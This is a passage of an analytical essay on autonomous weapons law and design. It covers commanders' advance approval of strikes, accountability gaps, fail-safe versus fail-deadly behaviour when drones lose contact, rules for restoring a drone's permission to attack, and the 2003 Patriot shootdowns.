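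His story does show that several sources can agree and still be wrong, even when the person deciding is on the mountainside and trusts the people reporting. That should worry anyone who approves attacks hours ahead on the same kinds of evidence. He supports his claim that AI "computes; it does not judge" with a separate argument, that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which by reading the whole scene. This argument is close to the one in *Losing Humanity* and applies mostly to weapons that attack people.

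The commander's knowledge of the weapon can also go out of date. The Lieber Institute article describes a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that targeting software no longer recognises them. Friendly forces then need to update the software, perhaps within hours, and any error rate the commander learned beforehand applies to the old version.

### Whether the facts will hold until the strike

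A commander's judgment at launch justifies a later strike only if nothing important has changed in between. The case for approving lethal force in advance depends mostly on this assumption. Little is likely to change in the 40 seconds before a shell lands, but conditions have much more time to change while a drone searches for three hours.

A simple model shows how quickly an estimate can spoil. Suppose a commander has confirmed that no civilians are in the area, and that civilians turn up there independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* an hour. The chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). With invented but realistic rates, the chance that the area is still empty is:

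| Place and average rate of arrival | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert site, one a day | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 78% |
| Edge of a village, two an hour | 97% | 72% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| Town street, one a minute | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Distance matters because it takes time to cover. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 50 kilometres away, before it starts searching. The size of the area matters because about twice as many people will usually enter an area twice as large. Civilians in wartime often move in groups, so a road may stay empty for hours and then fill with 40 people at once. The law allows some risk to civilians, so one arrival does not make an attack unlawful. But the commander weighed a particular number of civilians when approving the attack,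 and that number stays accurate much longer in a desert than in a town.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide by a Swedish aid organisation, explains that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates and must account for changes on the ground. When the link is jammed, the commander cannot respond to those changes or call off the attack.

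A defender of advance approval can argue from the words "becomes apparent" that if the drone's link is dead, nothing becomes apparent to its commander, so there is no breach. The defender can also cite the Rendulic Rule, under which the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An American tribunal in Nuremberg established the rule after the Second World War, and it is named after one of the German generals tried there.

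Taken alone, that reading would let commanders escape the duty to cancel by choosing weapons that cannot report back. Other parts of Article 57 prevent this by requiring attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to consider civilian harm when choosing weapons. The duty also cannot mean that every weapon must be recallable, since gunners have never been able to call back a shell. The most sensible reading is between these two, and it requires commanders to have stronger reasons for expecting nothing to change the longer a weapon will be out of reach.

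In its review of the 2023 US directive, Human Rights Watch defends the word "control" against the Pentagon's preferred "judgment", because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that prevents harm. A commander who approves an attack in advance and then loses the link to the weapon has exercised judgment but can no longer physically act to prevent harm.

#### Surrender and wounds

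A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may also have surrendered, or been wounded too badly to defend himself, by the time the drone arrives. The law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded or unconscious. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, out of the fight. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, asked in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* how an autonomous weapon would spare injured soldiers when nobody is there to recognise that they are out of the fight.

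Wood lists the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote a 2015 article on recognising surrender, among the critics who think that autonomous weapons cannot respect it. Some of these critics say that a machine would have to read minds. Wood replies that the law requires only that the person give a clear signal, such as raised hands, a white flag or a spoken offer, and stop fighting. Software can learn to recognise such patterns, and some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, denies that autonomous weapons can recognise surrender, which is too strong as a general claim. But a sentry gun watches one strip of ground and can shout a warning, whereas a man in a wood at night has to notice the drone, understand that it is attacking him and get his hands up where its camera can see them, perhaps in two or three seconds.

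On wounded enemies, Wood replies that the law requires different things of different attackers. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, and must hold his fire. The pilot of a jet making repeated passes over the same trench usually cannot tell, and the law does not require him to. Wood would treat an autonomous weapon the same way, according to its distance and its sensors. Awkwardly, a weapon with worse sensors would then face a lower standard when it attacks. Wood answers that a weapon's limitations do not excuse anyone, and that they determine where a commander may use it at all.

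The Protocol also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood infers that an autonomous weapon must either be able to recognise people who are out of the fight or make only a single strike, so that it cannot come back and kill the people it has wounded. A commander can write the single-strike limit into the order before launch, and the limit still works if the weapon is jammed.

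#### A warship, a radar site and a town

When a warship's automatic defences, such as Aegis, fire at incoming missiles, circumstances have little time to change because the missiles arrive within seconds or minutes. The missiles cannot surrender, and nobody is inside them. Gisel told AFP that on the high seas, against missiles with a recognisable signature, the risk to civilians remains limited, and the ICRC does not ask for a ban on such defences.

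A strike on a radar site in a desert is a harder case. Suppose a commander sends a radar-hunting munition on an hour-long flight to a site that a satellite photographed that morning. By the invented figures above, there is a 96 percent chance that no civilian has turned up. A radar's transmissions are also good evidence of what it is. But the enemy may have moved the radar, and the munition might find another one elsewhere. Gisel warns that such a weapon could dive on a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. If the order confines the weapon to the photographed site and to one strike, the facts should hold for an hour and perhaps for several. If the weapon may attack any radar within 50 kilometres, the commander needs to know about every clinic and airport in that area.

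A commander may send a drone to search a town for fighters who wear no uniforms. Wood admits that when no fighting is going on, it will probably be practically impossible for a machine to tell these fighters from civilians, but he says it is just as hard for soldiers. He proposes treating everyone as a civilian until they take a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at somebody. Civilians who do this lose their protection only while they do it, so a lawful target may be protected again five minutes later.

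A commander who approves the search at noon therefore has no facts about that man and can only approve a rule. The outcome then depends on whether the software can establish the facts in the second before it fires. Wood thinks software can often tell whether someone is armed and where the weapon is pointing. But he notes that civilians in failed states may carry the same guns as the fighters, and that a lookout with a mobile phone may be taking a direct part in the fighting while looking like anyone else. A cautious program would miss the lookout, and it could still shoot a shopkeeper who was aiming at looters.

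Lawyers who want more than the existing rules but less than a ban have tried to build these differences into a standard. Cook accepts that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, but thinks they differ enough from earlier weapons to need a further requirement of "meaningful human control". He considers that phrase useless without a definition, and proposes testing each system by time, geography and discernment.

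Some legal scholars go further and would make human choice of each target the default, with exceptions that states agree on for particular weapons and uses. They would let a crew merely supervise a system that only defends against missiles. A person would have to confirm an attack on an inhabited radar site in a desert before the weapon fired, and would have to choose every target in a town. A weapon could search and attack on its own only if the limits on area and time were so narrow that each strike was traceable to its operators. They argue that a person can catch errors a machine would miss, bear criminal responsibility, and make a moral decision about a life.

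The scheme fits the examples well, but it has a military drawback. If a drone needs confirmation over the desert, it can't strike the radar once the enemy jams its link, even though the commander may have excellent reasons to think that nothing there has changed. For a fixed site, a short flight and a single strike, the commander's earlier confirmation seems good enough.

### Whether a named person answers for the result

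Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a "responsibility gap". For example, the drone might destroy an ambulance, which would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately. A war crime conviction generally requires intent or knowledge. The commander approved attacks on launchers and believed the test results. The programmers never imagined an ambulance with a folded ladder on its roof, and the testers had no ambulances on their range. Each of them contributed a little, in good faith, so perhaps nobody is guilty.

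Wood replies that an autonomous weapon is not an agent, and that its behaviour is predictable enough to trace back to the person who sent it. If a commander cannot predict what a weapon will do, sending it was the wrongful act. This argument works for a reckless commander, although courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. It works less well for a careful commander. The Rendulic Rule protects commanders who judged reasonably on what they knew, so it would protect the commander whose drone hit the ambulance.

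Commanders who send soldiers are also protected when they make honest mistakes, so mistakes for which nobody is guilty are not new. Autonomous weapons change what an investigator can examine. If a person flew the drone that hit an ambulance, that person looked at the ambulance just before the strike and can explain what they saw. If the drone chose the target itself, the last human judgment may have been made three hours earlier. The investigator can still ask the commander what he knew and why he expected it to stay true. If that expectation was reasonable and the situation changed anyway, the inquiry ends there. How much a named person can answer for therefore depends partly on how long the facts could be expected to stay true.

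Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’* (2026) argues instead that the debate focuses on the wrong accountability gap. On 4 August 2026 a Russian drone chased a 52-year-old vegetable seller through a market in Kherson, in southern Ukraine. He held up a handful of garlic to the camera to show the operator what he was. The operator detonated the drone anyway and wounded him. A United Nations commission concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the area amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. People made these decisions and investigators can attribute them, but no court has been able to get hold of the defendants.

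Human control does not guarantee accountability or mercy. But failing to punish known culprits is a poor reason to create cases that have no culprit. A prosecutor who one day gets custody of the Kherson operator will have footage and a person who watched it. States can and should pay compensation for what their weapons do, even when no one is guilty, but compensation does not replace a trial.

### The claim that machines should not kill even accurately

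Many people would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers, nothing changed during the flight, and a commander accepted full responsibility. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026). When a weapon picks its own victims, nobody has decided that a particular person should die. Gisel says that such weapons reduce human beings to data and leave a machine process to decide who lives and dies. Sparrow has argued that even in war we owe it to the people we kill to acknowledge them as persons.

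Heller thinks the objection assumes that a machine "decides" to kill as a person does, when it only runs a program. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's article, replies that the objection does not need this assumption, because it concerns a machine taking over a role in which people used to exercise judgment, whatever one calls what the machine does. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds a historical worry, that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. This is a reason to fear what a government could do with a large supply of such weapons, but a weaker reason to object to a single lawful strike on soldiers, since many people took part in those atrocities.

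The central question is whether someone about to die in war is owed a decision about them in particular. If so, much ordinary warfare does not meet that standard. Gunners who shell a trench do not know who is in it, and a bomber crew does not decide about each soldier in a barracks. A defender of the objection can reply that the gunners at least chose that trench on that day, whereas an order to attack "armed men" covers anyone who comes along. That difference is real, but it is one of degree.

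A better argument against advance approval may be that a soldier can choose to spare someone. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not require it. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep or weeping may let him live, while an autonomous weapon will not spare him if its rule covers him. This possibility means little with someone like the operator in Kherson, and nobody knows how often soldiers spare enemies they could lawfully kill. Still, a commander who approves a rule hours ahead removes the possibility for everyone the weapon will meet.

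The ICRC and Human Rights Watch apply the objection to only some autonomous weapons. Both want a ban on those that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict or control, with limits on the rest. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It appeared about two weeks after a review conference in Geneva failed to agree to open treaty negotiations (ICRC, 2026).

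The distinction between attacking people and attacking objects is useful, although it is blurred because radars and tanks have crews. A tank will still be a tank when the drone reaches it, but a man with a rifle may have put it down, been wounded, or only been guarding his shop. This is a reason to be much stricter about approving attacks on people in advance, even for someone who finds the moral objection unconvincing.

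## What a weapon does when contact is lost

Contact is lost when the operator can no longer direct or stop the weapon because the link has failed or become too poor to use. A drone that sends one blurred picture every 20 seconds still has a working radio, but an operator who sees a bus in that picture cannot stop the attack in time.

A weapon can lose contact with its operators because of jamming, a hill that blocks the signal or a broken antenna, and radio barely works under water. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises American forces to assume that in their next major war links will be denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. If they are, the behaviour chosen for a lost link may govern much of a drone's flight. Hall (2017) points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that a system's degree of autonomy may vary over time as it moves in and out of contact with its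 operators.

### Three behaviours, and what drones actually do

Suppose the operator had marked the launcher beside the barn a minute before the jamming began. A fail-safe drone attacks nothing. A drone on the middle setting, which completes an attack already chosen, hits the marked launcher and ignores a second one that it passes on the way. A fail-deadly drone can hit either of them, or one that nobody has seen, within the limits of its order. If the marked launcher has driven off, a drone on the middle setting has to abandon the attack, because searching for the launcher would soon mean choosing among launchers, as with Tan's scattered tanks.

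People use "fail-safe" and "fail-deadly" differently. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, calls a vehicle "fail-safe" if it still strikes the targets that people authorised before the link failed, as a cruise missile does. Scharre adds a "fail-dangerous" category, in which the vehicle may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. No person selects the target of such a defensive shot, so it is a narrow form of fail-deadly behaviour, and Scharre accepts that it is technically fully autonomous. When an official promises a fail-safe weapon, it is worth asking whether it would stop attacking altogether after losing contact or still strike targets already authorised.

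Real weapons can do many things after losing contact, and most of them fall under fail-safe:

| What the weapon does | Behaviour | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys itself | Fail-safe | The explosion and debris land on whatever is below |
| Returns to its launch point | Fail-safe | It may lose its way without satellite signals, or lead the enemy to its crew |
| Loiters until the link returns | Fail-safe | Its fuel runs out, and it needs another instruction for that moment |
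| Keeps sensing and recording, with attacks disabled | Fail-safe | Nobody sees what it has found until the link returns |
| Finishes the attack on the selected target | Completing a chosen attack | Civilians may have arrived since the selection |
| Fires only at whoever attacks it | Narrow fail-deadly | Software has to judge who is attacking |
| Searches for new targets | Fail-deadly | Software has to recognise the targets, and nobody can stop a mistaken attack |

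Designers can combine these behaviours in sequence. A drone might loiter for ten minutes, fly home if contact is not restored, and destroy itself if it cannot navigate there. A drone that loiters for ten minutes and then starts hunting for targets is still fail-deadly, because loitering only delays the attack.

A fail-safe weapon can still do harm, because the term covers only its attacks. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that as the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats in May 2025, boats running shared autonomy software rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. Two months later, in another test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one rammed it, vaulted over its deck and crashed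 back into the water (The Japan Times, 2025). These boats stopped because of software trouble rather than a lost link, but a boat set to halt whenever it loses contact would sit in the water in the same way, and an aircraft cannot halt at all.

### A lost link is not a malfunction

Scharre says an autonomous system has failed when it no longer behaves as its operator intended. By that definition, a drone that loses contact because of jamming and flies home as instructed has not failed, and a weapon can fail even when its link is working.

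In June 2025, a drone boat capsized a towboat at a harbour near the Port Hueneme naval base in California. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the story from *Project Maven*, a book by Katrina Manson. The towboat was pulling the drone boat out to sea with its autonomy mode off when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that disabled the safety lock, and the autonomy mode came on. In that mode the drone boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, zigzagged and capsized the towboat, whose captain had no way of taking control. The drone boat then turned back and headed for him in the water until another captain steered his own vessel between them. The incident took three minutes. No lost-contact setting would have helped, because the radio was working and delivered the wrong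 command. The engineers' fix was a physical button that blocks such commands.

A malfunction and a lost link need different remedies. An operator can often limit the damage from a malfunctioning weapon while the link works. A working weapon that loses its link does whatever somebody chose for it in advance. The dangerous case is a weapon that malfunctions while the link is down. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that software "kill switches" work only while the link does and the weapon still responds to commands. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the crews were beside their machines and could disable them by hand, which a crew 50 kilometres from its drone cannot do.

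### Permission that survives and permission that appears

The term "fail-deadly" is familiar from nuclear strategy, where it can mean that losing contact with the leadership triggers an attack. An autonomous drone can be fail-deadly without such a trigger. If its order permits attacks on launchers in the valley until 15:00 and jamming cuts the link at 14:20, the permission stays in force, and the drone may still attack the same targets.

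Under other orders, jamming changes what the drone may do. An order could require the operator to confirm each attack while the link works and drop that requirement when the link fails, so jamming would allow the drone to attack without confirmation. An order could also direct the drone to attack because the link has failed, for instance by striking the transmitter that is jamming it.

Contact can fail by accident, as when a hill blocks the signal. If the drone's permission to use force stays the same, the only added danger is that nobody can stop it. But if the permission widens when contact is lost, the drone may kill without confirmation because it flew behind a hill. The enemy or the terrain can bring the wider permission into force at any moment, so anyone who writes such an order has approved that permission from the start and should justify it on that basis.

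Builders can also leave out the communication link, so that the operator loses contact with the weapon at launch. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that after the July 2026 strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, investigators found a Russian drone with cameras and a processor but apparently no antenna for an operator.

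### The operator as a fail-safe

In this debate, "fail-safe" can also mean a person. Scharre distinguishes three jobs that an operator may do during an attack: steering the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and stepping in when the weapon fails or the situation changes. Scharre calls the third job the human as fail-safe, and an operator who loses the link can no longer do it.

Scharre gives an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia, using coordinates from headquarters. One launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers by watching an infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later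 showed no radar and clearly showed the outline of an Orthodox church.

If the link had failed 15 seconds before impact, a fail-safe setting that sent the weapon into a field would have spared the church, but it would also have spared a radar. A weapon set to complete its chosen attack would have hit the church, because the coordinates were the chosen target. With a fail-deadly weapon, the outcome would have depended on whether its software could tell a steeple from a radar.

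Completing a chosen attack is the easiest setting to defend because a person picked the target. The US directive prescribed it in 2012 for semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned vehicles. But the person may have picked wrongly, as the church example shows, and the last look before impact sometimes reveals the mistake.

### What an enemy can buy with a jammer

The main argument for fail-deadly weapons is that fail-safe ones encourage jamming. If every drone stops attacking when its link fails, a jammer protects everything within its range and, unlike a missile battery, does not run out of ammunition. After two raids have turned back, any competent enemy will park a jammer beside each launcher. The launchers will then keep firing, perhaps at a city, so fail-safe behaviour can lead to civilian deaths as well as military ones.

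If a drone is set to complete attacks that a person has already chosen, jamming its radio link protects only the targets that nobody had selected before the link failed. The drone can still destroy a bridge, fuel depot or launcher selected earlier, provided it can find its way there.

Armed forces can also try to avoid losing contact. Wiggins (2026) describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, which makes them immune to radio jamming. The cable limits where the drone can go, and if it snaps, the crew still faces the question of what the drone should do without contact. Scharre suggests putting operators closer, because the jam-resistant links that capable militaries have work only at short range. These links also have little bandwidth, but approving one target doesn't need much. A drone could send an image of the target and its surroundings to a person in a nearby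 aircraft or vehicle, who would approve or refuse the strike.

A fail-deadly weapon has no good substitute against a mobile launcher far behind the front that appears after the link has failed and moves before anyone can come within radio range. Scharre wrote in 2016 that it was unclear how necessary fully autonomous attack weapons would be in contested areas. The need looks more real today, when Ukrainian drones have reportedly chosen targets by themselves after losing their link, but it does not settle whether a particular search is lawful. The case for letting a weapon attack after jamming cuts its link is strongest over open sea or empty desert, where the commander's earlier judgement about civilians stays valid longest. A commander can set one drone to hunt there and another to turn back near a town.

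Another argument for cutting the link is that an enemy cannot hack a weapon that receives no signals. Scharre calls this a strange choice, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and the operators would have given up any chance of retaking control.

### How one mistake spreads through a fleet

The main argument against fail-deadly weapons is that if one attacks the wrong target, nobody can stop it from repeating the mistake, or even learn of it. Scharre compares weapons that hunt radars and could share the same targeting software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew already knows or suspects is there. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to come across the wrong radar. Each carries one warhead, so each can make at most one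 wrong attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. It grows with the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the area within reach, the speed of attack and the time until a person can step in. When contact is lost, fail-deadly behaviour extends that time to the rest of the flight.

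The total then depends on how many identical weapons are in the air. A flaw in one copy of the software is probably in all of them, so an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can use it against the whole fleet. Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people along a front would make the same mistake in the same way.

As with the trucks mistaken for launchers, the number of encounters matters as much as the error rate. Scharre notes that a Pentagon advisory board counted Patriot's potential encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions. At two million encounters, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces would mean 200 attacks.

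Somebody signing a fail-deadly order relies on such rates, which are also hard to know. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Columbia was lost fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were nearer the truth.

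An unintended attack can also start a war. Scharre worries about an armed drone on patrol during a crisis, before any war has begun. If jamming cuts its link and it fires on a warship that would be a lawful target in wartime, it could start a war even though its software worked perfectly. The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports a similar fear in its summary of an article on autonomous warfare by the retired US general David Petraeus and others. Two sides' autonomous weapons could respond to each other at machine speed and within minutes produce an exchange of fire that no commander intended. Fail-safe is clearly the better setting for a peacetime patrol, because an enemy gains little from jamming when there is no war to win.

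### A raid by 40 drones, with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between fail-safe and fail-deadly settings. A commander sends 40 drones, each with one warhead, against launchers in a large area, and half of them lose contact. A drone with a working link hits a valid target 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 0.5 percent of the time. A fail-deadly drone that has lost contact hits a valid target 45 percent of the time and a wrong one 3 percent of the time.

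The 20 linked drones score 20 × 0.60 = 12 valid hits on average and 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 wrong strikes. If the other 20 are fail-safe, that is the whole result. If they are fail-deadly, they add 20 × 0.45 = 9 valid hits and 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 wrong strikes, which makes 21 and 0.7. The same sums for heavier jamming, in which 90 percent of the drones lose contact, give the right-hand columns:

| Setting | Valid hits, half cut off | Wrong strikes, half cut off | Valid hits, 90% cut off | Wrong strikes, 90% cut off |
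|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | 12 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Fail-deadly | 21 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 1.1 |

Under heavy jamming, a fail-safe raid of 40 drones hits only two or three launchers. Fail-deadly behaviour recovers most of the lost hits. It adds 9 hits and 0.6 wrong strikes when half the drones are cut off, and 16.2 hits and 1.08 wrong strikes when 90 percent are. The ratio is 15 extra hits per extra wrong strike in both cases, because each cut-off drone adds an average of 0.45 hits and 0.03 wrong strikes however many others are cut off.

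Harm can grow even when the ratio stays at 15 to 1. Over 100 raids, heavier jamming raises the fail-deadly total from 70 wrong strikes to 110, while valid hits fall from 2,100 to 1,860. The fail-safe total drops from 10 wrong strikes to 2, since fewer drones attack anything. A commander who agreed to 15 to 1 in a week of light jamming has not agreed to any particular amount of harm, because the enemy determines that amount by deciding how much to jam. A cap on the number of fail-deadly drones per raid would give the decision back to the commander.

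The figure of 15 valid hits per wrong strike is also an average over drones in different situations. Suppose that a quarter of the cut-off drones already had a target that a person had picked, and that these perform as well as linked ones. With half the fleet, or 20 drones, cut off, five complete their chosen attacks and add 3 valid hits for 0.025 wrong strikes, a ratio of 120 to 1. To keep the overall average at 45 and 3 percent, the other 15 must hit valid targets 40 percent of the time and wrong ones about 3.8 percent. Letting those 15 hunt for targets adds 6 valid hits for 0.575 wrong strikes, a ratio of between 10 and 11 to 1. A fail-deadly order should be compared with an order that only lets drones complete chosen attacks, and the hits it adds come at this lower ratio, not at 15 to 1.

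#### When the errors come together

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. If each cut-off drone errs independently 3 percent of the time, a raid with 20 of them will usually have at most one wrong strike. Eight or more would happen in fewer than one in ten million raids.

Suppose the software errs 1 percent of the time in most districts, but 41 percent of the time in the one district in 20 where farmers carry long irrigation pipes on their trucks. The average error rate is still 3 percent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 41 = 3). A raid on a district with the pipes hits about eight farm trucks, or about 15 if heavy jamming cuts off 36 drones. A tester who tried the drones in 20 districts picked at random would have a 36 percent chance of never encountering the pipes, in which case the tester would report an error rate of about 1 percent.

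The linked drones run the same software, so the pipes would fool them too. But their operators might refuse the first target, or see the first truck burning and call off the rest. Defense One likens such people to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. A commander can keep a weaker version of this safeguard without any radio link by launching the drones in waves and checking the results in between, for instance from a reconnaissance aircraft. If the first wave had ten drones and five were cut off, the farmers would lose about two trucks before anyone could stop the attack. Attacking in waves gives up surprise, since the launchers will have started to move by the second wave.

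Correlation also strengthens the case for fail-deadly drones. A jammer cuts off every drone around it, so "half lose contact" may mean that all 40 lose contact in one raid and none in the next. Fail-safe drones would then average 12 hits per raid, scoring 24 when they keep contact and none when they lose it. A commander who needs the launchers destroyed on the morning of a landing cannot rely on that average. Fail-deadly drones would still score 18 hits with all 40 cut off.

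### Permission that shrinks at once and returns slowly

A weapon's radio, camera and satellite positioning can degrade separately, recover for a few seconds and degrade again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed a rule for such cases in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Oktenli describes a loitering munition, an attack drone that circles while it looks for a target, operating within limits a commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade the camera picture. The software rightly withdraws the drone's permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the camera tracks a target steadily for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdrew it, the drone regains full permission to attack at the first good reading. Oktenli's rule, "Contract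 immediately, but recover deliberately," is meant to prevent this.

Engineers call this kind of asymmetry hysteresis. An ordinary thermostat turns a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because a heater that came on just below 20 and went off just above would switch constantly. Without a similar gap, an enemy who switches a jammer on for two seconds and off for two could make a drone lose and regain its permission to attack 15 times a minute. The enemy could also let the signal clear just when a decoy or a civilian truck fills the camera's view. If the drone needs 30 seconds of good readings before it may attack again, these short gaps in the jamming won't restore its permission.

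Oktenli sets out a four-part procedure but leaves the numbers to each weapon and mission, since a gun defending a ship against a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians. Designers first write down what must be true for the weapon to navigate, track or attack, so that lawyers and commanders can review the list before fielding. They then make the weapon lose permissions instantly and regain them only on evidence that lasts. They tie each regained permission to the evidence for it, so that if a drone loses sight of a vehicle at 14:02 and finds a similar one at 14:03, the old permission does not carry over. Finally, testers try to defeat the recovery rule with pulsed jamming and stale data, and plot what the drone is permitted to do from moment to moment.

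In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, published in June 2026, Oktenli proposes that before a high-stakes action the system should wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrives. The check should sit outside the AI model, where an enemy who deceives the model cannot reach it. A person would have to authorise any strike near protected civilian infrastructure. A jammed drone cannot receive that authorisation, so the design is fail-safe for such a strike.

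One objection to narrowing a weapon's permissions when signals are bad is that the enemy will jam continuously to protect himself from attack. Oktenli replies that full permission does not defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon act on poor information. Oktenli considers it better to decide in advance which useful functions the weapon will keep, so that it loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A drone that may no longer attack can still navigate, watch, track a target, relay data or fly to a set place. The design may even allow attacks on some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while requiring fresh outside confirmation for others.

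This reply is good when the jamming also spoils the drone's estimate of its position or its view of the target. It is weaker when the jamming cuts only the radio, because the camera's evidence that the object is a launcher is as good as before and only the link to the operator is lost. Whether the drone may still attack depends on whether the permission rested on the camera's evidence or on the operator's ability to stop a mistake. Oktenli's procedure makes the designers write down which one, but doesn't tell them which to choose. If the minimum includes attacks on targets that the drone finds for itself, the weapon is still fail-deadly, though more restrained.

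The slow return stops the enemy from switching permission on, but it also makes it cheaper for the enemy to keep permission off, a drawback the article does not address. The article notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. If a drone needs 30 seconds of clean signal, a one-second pulse every 25 seconds will keep it from ever attacking, with the jammer silent 96 percent of the time.

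Fresh input from the operator, an option Oktenli mentions, may be part of the answer. The gap between two pulses is too short to prove that the link has recovered, but long enough for a short coded message approving an attack on one launcher. The drone could then complete that attack without regaining its wider permission to hunt.

Nobody has yet shown that a scheme for withdrawing and restoring a weapon's authority works on a real weapon. Oktenli's technical report *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026) describes a formula that computes an authority value between 0 and 1 from the quality of the operator's control, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment and trust in the sensors. The formula multiplies by sensor trust, so a drone that cannot trust its sensors at all has no authority. A companion report, *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)*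 (2026), describes how authority is restored. It scores recovery on five kinds of evidence, including the operator's confirmation and the time since the lockout, and returns permission in four phases. More than 27,000 simulated trials support CARA, but both reports list hardware tests as future work. Simulation can check that the formula behaves as its designer specified, but it cannot establish how many seconds of clean signal are enough when an enemy controls the jamming pulses.

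## What has happened when machines were given permission to fire

Combat has provided some of the evidence that simulation cannot, but only a handful of cases are public, and the best documented are more than 20 years old. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

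Patriot's radar finds and classifies objects in the sky, and its launchers fire missiles at the threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode of its Patriot missile system. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and early studies suggested that its software handled ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step. After the war, the Army trusted the mode, which Hawley thought was unjustified.

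By 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It had no general role in shooting down aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A crew fired on the Tornado under that standing permission.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. Their equipment sent the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an inquiry that had the wreckage, the flight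 recorder and witness statements from both countries. The summary does not state which mode the battery was in.

The inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats, not on false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

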